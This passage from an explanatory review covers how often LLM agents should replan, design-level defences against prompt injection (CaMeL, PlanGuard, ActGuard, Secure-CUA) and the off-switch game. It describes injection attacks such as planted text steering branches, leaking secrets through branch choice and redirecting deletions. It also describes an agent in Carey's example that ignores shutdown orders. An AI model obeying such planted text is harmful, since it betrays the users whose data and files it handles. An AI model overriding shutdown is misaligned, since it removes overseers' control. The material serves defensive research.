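Scores varied much less than output did. Planning every four steps raised the score by about a tenth over never planning, but produced 20 times as much output. Planning at every step more than tripled that output and lost most of the gain in score.

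A second environment gave more direct evidence of indecision. The agent had to navigate a network of points while seeing only nearby connections, and Paglieri and colleagues counted how often it returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most often, much like the simulated vehicle that kept changing sides. An agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, so having a plan reduced backtracking as long as the agent didn't rewrite it too often.

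Another possible cause is that frequent planning fills the model's input with text, which can distract it from the latest observation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the markers around a plan with similar markers from its training. In the network task, this stronger model did best when it planned once at the start or not at all. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the three models, did much worse in Crafter as it planned more often. The best planning frequency therefore depended on both the model and the task.

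Paglieri and colleagues also wanted an agent that could choose when to plan. Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it usually planned either at every step or not at all. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at intervals of two to 12 steps, and then practised the game with rewards for progress. The trained agent scored 0.387, slightly above the larger model's best score, with 85% less output. A version trained without plans scored 0.298.

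The imitation stage was essential. Without it, the agent that practised with planning scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of one that practised without planning. Even after both stages, another language model judged that the agent completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. The agent neither finished the remaining two in five or so in that time nor had a good reason to drop them.

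The trained agent also followed plans that a person wrote for it during the game. With this help, it collected a diamond, the last goal in Crafter, after about 20 attempts. It never collected one on its own.

### Planning on guesses or on known facts

How far ahead an agent can sensibly plan also depends on how much it knows. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with missing information. A *conservative* agent uses only facts it has been given or has observed, so its plan may end at the next unexplored room. An *aggressive* agent fills the gaps with guesses, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the environment rejects an action.

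In one of Huang and colleagues' two test environments, the agent must fetch a coin from a nine-room house. It knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. In some runs, the aggressive agents also received statistics about the 100 test houses, for instance that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The researchers used Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model either wrote the plan directly or described the problem in PDDL, a formal planning language, so that conventional software could find the plan.

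Both approaches had similar success rates, but the aggressive agents had far more failed attempts. Without the statistics, they saved few calls to the language model, because most of their guesses were wrong and each failure required a new plan. With the statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents but still had more failed attempts.

A long plan is risky even when each connection it relies on is likely to be real. If a plan relies on five connections, each with an independent 83% chance of being real, the whole plan works only 39% of the time. The aggressive agents that used PDDL still treated likely connections almost as facts. Standard PDDL makes this mistake easy because a connection is either in the description or not, with no simple way to mark it as probable.

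The 40% saving is probably close to a best case. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test houses, so the statistics were exactly right. They also withheld the statistics from the conservative agents, because their framework counts even using them to choose the next room as commitment. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the value of the information from the value of planning further ahead.

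The other environment was a five-room household, where the agent had to move an object and could use common sense about where things usually are. Agents that wrote their own plans showed the same trade-off. With PDDL, however, the aggressive agents failed less often and used fewer calls. Caution did not guarantee fewer failures when the agent had trouble describing the situation correctly.

In the nine-room house, agents that wrote their own plans did well with a mixed strategy, starting with guesses and switching to known facts after a set number of failures. This reduced failed attempts while using nearly as few calls as the aggressive strategy. Results with PDDL were less consistent. DeepSeek-Flash failed more often with the mixed strategy than with either pure one, mainly because it lost track of which room the agent was in.

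### Revising the plan after every step

Planning at every step did poorly in Crafter, but a similar design did well in *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In this design, the agent writes a plan for the whole task, takes one action and observes the result. It then revises only the remaining steps, using the old plan as the starting point.

They compared this with ReAct on six sets of tasks, including household errands, crafting recipes and word puzzles. Without extra training, three small models averaged 48.7, 47.3 and 53.0 points with the revised plan, versus 41.0, 41.7 and 49.4 with ReAct. ReAct also reasons after every observation, so the comparison supports keeping a plan for the whole task but doesn't show that every step is the best interval for revising it.

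Training raised the scores to around 70. Lu and colleagues trained each model first to follow a plan, then to write better plans, and then to do both at once. When they trained separate models for planning and acting, the average score fell by three to five points. A frequently revised plan may be more useful to an agent that has learned to follow its own plans, which was also the case for the trained Crafter agent.

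Planning at every step didn't always take longer. On complex tasks, a trained agent that revised its plan took about 22 seconds, compared with 30 for ReAct, because it made fewer mistakes. On short tasks, where there were few mistakes to avoid, it took about eight seconds, compared with six for ReAct.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied how a single revision changes a plan. Their agents carried out 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. An agent first listed its main steps, then tried to complete each one by clicking, typing and searching. If it repeatedly failed at a step, it could continue from the last success or start again with a new plan.

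After replanning, the agent's plans looked less like those people had written for the same tasks. With GPT-5-nano, the share of human steps that had an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 61% to 56% when it planned in ordinary language, and from 68% to 59% when it used PDDL. Yet the agent completed more of its steps and tasks. A person who plans without trying the website may assume it has a filter or menu that isn't there, while an agent that has already failed once has a little more information about what the site offers. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether replanning has helped.

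Better plans had limited benefit because the agent often failed at clicking and typing. Even with plans written by people, it succeeded in only 36% of tasks. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and in a tenth of the failures it repeated the same action more than three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most trouble carrying out its steps, gained very little from replanning.

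### Why the results differ

The experiments use the word "replanning" for different things, and a failed action has different consequences in each.

| Experiment | What the agent does between plans | Does the world change by itself? | What a failed action costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tileworld, Pollack | Acts, and considers only options that pass its filter | Yes, at a chosen rate | Time and missed points |
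| Robot arm, Wang and colleagues | Carries out the listed actions until one fails | No | One of a limited number of plans |
| Crafter, Paglieri and colleagues | Reads each observation and chooses each action with the plan in view | Yes, but it waits while the agent thinks | Time, and sometimes health |
| Nine-room house, Huang and colleagues | Carries out the listed actions until one fails | No | One of a limited number of attempts |
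| Live websites, Aghzal and colleagues | Reads each page and chooses each action | Yes | Time, and sometimes a wrong page |

The second column matters most for interpreting the Crafter result, because an agent that planned every four steps still looked at the game before every move and could step away from a monster without rewriting its plan. The result therefore supports changing plans less often, but not observing less often. The shared-drive agent could similarly compare each pair of files just before deleting one, while keeping its plan to gather everything under "Projects".

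Planner quality accounts for some of the disagreement. Replanning helps when the new plan is usually better than the old one, but Llama-4-Maverick's new plans often weren't better in the box-packing task. A strong planner may also gain little from replanning often if the task is easy, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the network task. Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so the intervals that worked best for them may not suit current models. If Paglieri and colleagues' formula is roughly right, better planners should be able to replan more often without becoming erratic.

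Wang and colleagues deliberately left out changing environments because these would naturally favour short replanning intervals. But planning takes time, so very short intervals can also be a disadvantage when the environment changes quickly. If each action takes one second and each plan takes five, a job with 40 actions takes four minutes when the agent plans before every action and a minute and a half when it plans before every fourth. Each plan also relies on an observation that is already five seconds old when the agent starts to act on it, so slow planning introduces the kind of delay that made the tank's level swing. Crafter doesn't show these effects because the game pauses while the agent plans.

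Robots that learn their movements from demonstrations face the same problem within fractions of a second. Many of them use *action chunking*, in which a neural network outputs a short sequence of movements from one observation and the robot carries out several of them before the next observation. This gives the network time to compute and keeps the robot from switching back and forth between two good options, such as reaching round a cup on the left or on the right. However, the robot reacts late if somebody moves the cup, and its motion can jerk where one sequence ends and the next begins. Newer designs carry part of the old plan forward, as the memory method did for the simulated vehicle. They compute the next sequence while the robot is still moving and match its beginning to the movements already under way.

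For language models, seeing the old plan helps but doesn't reliably prevent indecision. The agents in Crafter and the network task could read their previous plan too, and those that planned at every step still backtracked most. These agents had no switching threshold. Paglieri and colleagues came closest to one when they penalized the agent for each token of a plan during training. The agent then planned less often and wrote shorter plans, with little effect on its score. Unlike a threshold, this penalty discourages good and bad new plans equally.

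How much an agent should guess depends on the consequences of a failed action. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where good background information is available and mistakes do little harm, as on a familiar website where a wrong click is easy to undo. For a laboratory procedure with irreversible steps, they recommend conservative planning despite the extra calls. They have not tested this advice outside their two simulated environments, where a failed action changes nothing. For example, an agent that tries to walk through a wall gets an error message and stays in the same room. By contrast, deleting the wrong file usually produces no error, so a count of failed attempts would miss it.

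## Agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text

Nobody tried to mislead the agents in these experiments. But an agent that works on a shared drive, in an inbox or on the open web reads text written by strangers, some of whom may want to change what it does.

An agent that reads the planted sentence about the finance folder should learn only that a file contains that sentence. If it concludes that the owner has approved the folder's removal, its state feedback is false. If it then adds the removal to its task, it is treating the false observation as goal feedback from the owner, who sent none. Planted text can therefore change the agent's goal, whereas the obstacle that followed the simulated vehicle could only make one route look worse than another.

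Prompt injection works because the harness joins the user's instructions and the text of emails or web pages into a single sequence before passing them to the language model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another. A ReAct agent is especially vulnerable because it chooses each action right after reading the latest result.

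Developers can train a model to resist instructions planted in untrusted text, or add a filter to detect them. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 63%. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites tests in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one.

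*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends the *plan-then-execute* design, in which the agent fixes its plan first and text that arrives later can't add a step to it.

### How CaMeL handles a request

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. In Willison's account, CaMeL proceeds as follows:

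1. A *privileged* language model reads the user's request but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The program passes the email to a second, *quarantined* language model, which has no tools. This model has to return an email address and nothing else, and the privileged model never sees the answer.
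4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for the email tool. If the user already trusts the address, the message goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

Willison had proposed the two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), but without the labels and rules. In that version, text in the email could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the program would send the message there.

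A CaMeL program uses state feedback, so it isn't strictly an open-loop plan. For example, it can compare two files just before deleting one and act on the result. Only the rule for using that feedback is fixed, as with the tank's controller, where the measured level determines how much to pump but can't change the target. The planted sentence about the finance folder has no effect on such a program, because no line of the program removes the folder and the model that wrote the program never reads the sentence.

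### Security and completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

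Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show a much larger drop in the number of tasks it completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, so a better-tuned version might complete more.

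In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its rules on where data may go, to separate their effect from that of the fixed plan. Without the rules, one category of attack succeeded in 138 of 141 runs with one model. With them, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed only half as many tasks. The fixed plan was therefore not enough to stop attacks on its own, and the rules that did stop them caused much of the loss in completed tasks.

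That loss may be avoidable. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which labels all data and always enforces its rules. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without rules, and it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the agent's plan had marked untrusted data as trusted.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *control flow* from *data flow*. A fixed plan protects control flow, which is which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. It doesn't protect data flow, which covers the contents that pass from one action to the next and the answers that decide between branches.

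Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a company report, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Someone who controls the website that hosts the report can't add a step to this plan, but they can put harmful text in the report, and the agent will deliver that text to the chief executive by following its plan.

A planned choice can go wrong in the same way. If the program for the shared drive uses a quarantined model to check whether two documents have the same content, text in one of them may cause the model to wrongly answer yes. The program then deletes a file the owner needed. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, because the attacker decides which planned branch the agent takes.

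Which branch a program takes can also reveal secrets. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL's usual tracking marks a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is high, that branch doesn't run, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. A later step that sends a message only if the variable is "rich" then passes the check. Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the software that restarts a blocked program. Whether the rules block an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

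*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists trust in the user's first message as a gap. The privileged model treats everything in that message as an instruction, including any text the user pasted from elsewhere.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys planted text

Dongol calls an agent *relatively secure* if it leaks nothing that a *reference agent* doesn't also leak. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitoring software, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A stricter rule, that nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data, would rule out a useful assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times.

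To make this precise, let Act(r) be the texts that the attacker supplies during a run r, and Obs(r) the messages the attacker receives. Two runs r₁ and r₂, with secrets σ₁ and σ₂, leak the pair (σ₁, σ₂) if

$$\mathrm{Act}(r_1)=\mathrm{Act}(r_2)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Obs}(r_1)\neq\mathrm{Obs}(r_2).$$

The attacker did the same thing in both runs but saw different results, and so can tell the two secrets apart. Relative security requires that whenever two runs of the agent leak a pair of secrets, two runs of the reference agent with the same starting memory and trusted inputs leak that pair too. The attacker may use a different text with the reference agent.

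If an email tells the meeting assistant to send the user's calendar and the assistant obeys, this isn't a leak under the definition, because a genuine meeting request would have led to the same disclosure. If the email also gets the assistant to include a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a *fence*. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could call. With a fence, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model follows injected instructions. Dongol also assessed 25 small example agents, using proofs checked in Isabelle/HOL.

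| Defence in the example | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text so that the model won't obey it | Leaks | The worst possible model obeys marked text too |
| A fence at the first untrusted read | Secure | The monitor refuses the injected call |
| A limit of one message, which the plan sends before reading | Secure | No message remains for the attacker |
| A limit of one message, which the plan sends after reading | Leaks | The injected message can go first |
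| User approval of the email tool | Leaks | An injected message can use the approval |
| User approval of the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker sees timing | Only the approved text can go out |
| Two models, no labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy private notes into its answer |
| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Secure, unless the attacker sees refused requests | The monitor refuses the honest reply as well |
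| The same labels, with a plan that branches on the answer | Leaks | The choice of branch reveals the secret |

Each example isolates one mechanism, so the table doesn't rate complete products. For instance, the last row models CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which is meant to close this leak by labeling values according to the conditions that control them, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

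The definition covers only what an attacker learns, which leaves a large gap for an agent that deletes files. An injection could make the agent delete the finance folder without telling anyone, and the agent could still count as secure. On the shared drive, the harness could withdraw the email and upload tools before the agent opens the first file, since clearing duplicates needs neither, but it couldn't withdraw the delete tool because the task requires it. A monitor that refuses every action also counts as secure, so designers have to test usefulness separately. If the reference agent tells the attacker whether one guess at a code is right, an agent that reveals the whole code still passes, because for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart.

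### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works poorly when the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without rules, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The plan stayed fixed, but the attacker could choose the actions, and two injections succeeded.

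Rules don't fully solve this either. In one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original tests, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. The agent couldn't tell the false payment details from real ones. The other case was a quirk of the scoring, which counted word-for-word quotations from hotel reviews as an attack.

Researchers who work on such designs accept that the designs suit only some tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns are designed to prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

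A plan can also fail because the planner lacks facts. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo and legitimate instructions from third parties. Plans that three models made at the start matched what the agents later did in only 10% to 16% of cases without an attack, and in no cases under attack. Predictions of only the next step were right in 59% to 72% of cases without an attack. This gap is unsurprising, because if each step has a 72% chance of going as predicted, all six steps in a chain will do so only 14% of the time. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks in a test under attack.

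### Fixed plans for agents that use a screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. These agents seem poorly suited to a fixed plan because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so it has to write a program that covers every situation it predicts might arise. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks the description against a condition such as "the login page is open", and the program takes the matching branch.

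| Average plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 40 |

About half of a computer-use plan consists of fallback steps that don't run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks without protection. The protected version solved 28% of these on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The paper's summary reports the 57%, but reaching that rate in practice would require someone to pick out the successful attempt. The failed attempts may also leave changes behind on a real computer.

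Foerster and colleagues also tried Fides, a design that calls the isolated planner again before each step. On a set of 60 tasks, Fides solved 33% at the first attempt and 67% within five attempts, compared with 42% and 65% for the single plan. Fides used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the single plan used about twice as many. Frequent replanning brought no clear benefit when the planner couldn't see the screen.

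Branch steering remained possible, since an advertisement that imitated a routine cookie notice could lead the agent to another website. Neither of two extra checks reliably stopped such tricks. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness, in which misleading page content made the quarantined model return the wrong position for a button. In four of five runs, the agent voted against one post when it should have voted for another, although the program ran exactly as written.

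Their own system, Secure-CUA, commits to only one action at a time. Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description:

1. The software covers everything that outsiders wrote, such as reviews and advertisements, with labelled placeholders.
2. A planning model looks at the covered screen and writes a small program for the next action, which is to take the text of the review and type it into the description field.
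3. An isolated model reads the review and returns the text. The planning model never sees it.
4. Another model finds the description field on the covered screen, and the software types the text there.
5. The software covers the new screen, and the planning model writes the next program.

Secure-CUA thus has a control horizon of one action, like a ReAct agent, but it replans from the parts of the screen that an attacker can't write to. Untrusted text can still fill a field or determine a choice if the small program allows it.

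Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 tasks on copies of websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum, using three models from 2026 and five runs per task. Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of the tasks, an unprotected agent 55.1% and the computer-use version of CaMeL 13.2%. Secure-CUA's lead over CaMeL probably overstates the benefit of replanning, because CaMeL's planner was always GPT-5, an older model. Secure-CUA used 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long.

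None of these runs included an attack. The case for Secure-CUA's security rests on a proof that assumes the software labels every piece of untrusted content correctly. For the tests, the researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand. If a rule treated customer reviews as part of the shop's own page, the planning model would read them like any other text.

### Checking actions against a prediction

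An agent can also read everything and choose its own actions, while separate software compares each action with a plan or prediction. In Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, an isolated planner reads only the user's request and lists the expected actions. When the agent tries to act, PlanGuard has three possible responses:

- It allows an action that exactly matches the list.
- It blocks a tool that isn't on the list.
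- If the tool is on the list but the details differ, it asks a language model whether the difference is harmless.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks. To make the test harder, they told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output. Attacks then succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless actions in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often over trivial differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek". Adding the language-model check reduced these rates to 1% and 3%, or 1.49% overall.

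The perfect score is for an easier problem than the one CaMeL's labels address. InjecAgent lists the attackers' tools separately from the users' tools, so the check on tool names probably stopped most of the attacks. An attacker who changes the recipient of an expected email has to get past the language-model check instead. That check reads the agent's stated reasoning, which planted text may already have influenced. PlanGuard also has the limits of planning in advance, since it blocks any tool that isn't in the plan.

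ActGuard avoids this by predicting only the next step. Each time the agent acts, it also names one to three tools that it expects to use next. An unexpected tool isn't forbidden, but it triggers a search for the text that caused the change. ActGuard hides one passage s at a time and measures how the probabilities of the chosen tool f and the expected tool g change. Apart from a correction for the length of tool names, the score is

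$$\Delta(s)=\ln\frac{P(f)}{P(f\text{ without }s)}-\ln\frac{P(g)}{P(g\text{ without }s)}.$$

Suppose the shared-drive agent's expected action was to compare two files, but it has now chosen to remove a folder. If hiding one sentence lowers the probability of removal from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of comparison from 0.2 to 0.7, that sentence scores about 3. ActGuard sends any passage with a score above zero to another language model. If that model classifies the passage as malicious, ActGuard masks it and the agent chooses its action again. ActGuard also traces the details of an action, such as an address, back to the text they came from. Without this tracing, the attack success rate in one group of tasks rose from 3% to 24.5%.

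The table shows results on AgentDyn under attack, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. DRIFT is a defence that checks departures from an initial plan.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 35.4% | 54 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 212 |
| DRIFT | 3.6% | 19.1% | 237 |
| ActGuard | 2.1% | 47.5% | 106 |

ActGuard gives up CaMeL's guarantee to complete these tasks. Its predictions are based on a history that may already contain planted text, and it relies on a language model to recognise an attack. Wang, Gu and colleagues tried repeating the planted text many times and addressing instructions to the checking model, and neither made attacks succeed more often. That is encouraging, but attackers may find other methods, and Willison's objection to filters that catch 99% of attacks also applies to ActGuard, which misses 2%.

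### Falsified sensor readings

Control engineers face a similar problem when somebody tampers with a sensor. The usual test compares each reading with the model's prediction and raises an alarm if the difference, the *residual*, is larger than noise would produce. If the tank's level is 1 and the pump removes 0.6, the next reading should be about 0.4, so a reading of 0.9 is suspicious. An attacker can evade this test by recording normal readings and replaying them while the real system goes off course. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, hid its activity this way. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the controller's inputs, which affects real readings but not recorded ones. The tank's controller could pump an extra 0.05 in or out at random and check that the level follows,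 though this makes control slightly less steady. ActGuard compares an action with a prediction, much as a residual test does, but no equation predicts what the next email should say, and a surprising email may be genuine.

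## Human approval before each step

When an agent can't tell whether a surprising email is genuine, it can ask the owner. An agent that asks before each deletion also learns about the auditor's request the next time it asks, whereas one that asked only at 9 a.m. never does. The best arguments for checking with a human this often come from a simple off-switch game and from MONA, a training method in which an overseer judges each step.

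### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied an agent that instead tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action, which is worth U to the person:

| Agent's choice | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would stop it |
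|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The person knows U, but the agent only knows how likely its possible values are. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. By waiting, the agent keeps the benefit of a good action and avoids the harm of a bad one. Compared with its best alternative, it gains

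$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could be good or bad, even if the agent is almost certain it is good.

Suppose the shared-drive agent is about to delete a folder of old drafts. Deleting it is worth +10 with probability 0.9, but −20 with probability 0.1 because the owner may still need it. Deleting it without asking has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Asking first raises this to 9 if the owner always decides correctly, because the owner would reject the harmful deletions.

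The agent gains from asking only if the answer depends on what the owner wants. If the owner answers by tossing a coin, asking is worth 3.5, half the value of acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an answer to a lightning strike, which also stops the agent but gives it no information about U.

With the same numbers, it is better to ask about each step separately. For ten independent folders like this one, correct answers are worth 90 in total. If the owner can only accept or reject the whole list, rejecting it makes sense only when at least four of the ten deletions are harmful, which happens about 1% of the time. A single question about the whole list is therefore worth about 70.3, barely more than the 70 from acting without asking.

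### Asking a person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Asking about the drafts is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.1 \times 20\,e = 9 - 11e.$$

This is more than 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

For a folder of photos, suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead. Deleting it at once is worth −2, so the best alternative to asking is doing nothing, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 6 − 14e, so it is better than doing nothing as long as e is below about 0.43.

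| Owner's error rate | Asking about the drafts (acting at once: 7) | Asking about the photos (doing nothing: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 |

So an owner who is wrong 30% of the time is worth asking about the photos but not the drafts. Each question also takes the owner's time. If that time counts as a loss of 1, the limit on e falls to 0.09 for the drafts and 0.36 for the photos. If it counts as a loss of 2, even an owner who is never wrong isn't worth asking about the drafts. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats deciding when to use limited human oversight as a separate problem from learning what the person wants.

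The value of asking also depends on which mistakes the owner makes. For the drafts, refusing every good deletion would reduce the value by 9, while approving every bad one would reduce it by only 2. If the owner approves everything, perhaps out of fatigue, asking is worth 7 minus the penalty for asking, compared with 7 for not asking. For the photos, approving everything is worth −2, which is worse than leaving the folder alone.

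Asking for confirmation can prevent some mistakes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) predicts that a robot designed to allow for human error will ask for confirmation more than once before it obeys a command. Suppose e is 0.1 and the agent deletes a folder only after two independent approvals. The value of asking about the photos rises from 4.6 to 4.78, but for the drafts it falls from 7.9 to 7.27, because the second question blocks more good deletions. In practice the two answers are rarely independent, because an owner who has confused two folders will probably confuse them again a minute later.

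Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the owner wrongly refuses a good deletion of the drafts 12% of the time but wrongly allows a bad one only 2% of the time, so asking is worth 7.9. With β = 10, it is worth 6.3, and the agent does better to act alone.

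If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction is an answer that overrides the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. Sometimes the agent is right not to ask, and the formula reflects this, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it has to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

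In the paper's calculations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An agent with more uncertainty than that was easier to stop but chose worse actions, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible.

### An agent that is too sure of itself

The reverse mistake, overconfidence, is more dangerous. If the agent believes that deleting the drafts is good with probability 0.99, it will ask only someone who errs less than 2% of the time. If the true probability is still 0.9 and the owner errs 5% of the time, the agent acts without asking and gets 7 on average, whereas asking would have given it 8.45.

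*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more extreme case. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. An agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The two values are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent read −50 as +54. The agent then calculates that the risky path is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants, so an order to shut down can't change its decision. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever orders the person gives.

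The agent used the person's orders as evidence, but stopping wasn't the best action under any of the possibilities in its model. Carey's alternative is to program the agent to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. The person can then order the safe path and shut the agent down if it takes the other one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it works only if the agent can't avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, and a faulty agent may have a reason to avoid them.

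Defenders of the original approach reply that an agent with accurate beliefs should sometimes overrule a mistaken person. As Carey explains, Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that overruling the person can't lower the expected reward if the agent has the right probabilities for what the person wants. They also proposed that the agent obey every order for an initial period and then check how well its model predicts those orders. Carey objects that this check catches only some errors, and that a shutdown button is meant for when other safeguards have failed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate over whether the agent's reliance on its own judgement is a feature or a bug.

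*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also rejects deriving obedience from uncertainty alone. It makes deference and preserving access to the off switch separate objectives that rank above the task. Such an agent weighs the usefulness of a deletion only when choosing among options that leave the owner in control. This removes the calculation that led the overconfident agent to act alone, but the designers still have to define the higher objectives correctly.

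### Systematic errors and missing information

Random mistakes by the owner gradually lower the value of asking, but systematic mistakes can eliminate it, because the owner may be wrong in exactly the cases where the agent needs help. An owner who judges folders by their names will approve the deletion of "old_drafts" however often the agent asks. It is even worse if the owner is, on average, less likely to allow better actions. The formula then gives a negative Δ however uncertain the agent is, so the agent never gains by asking.

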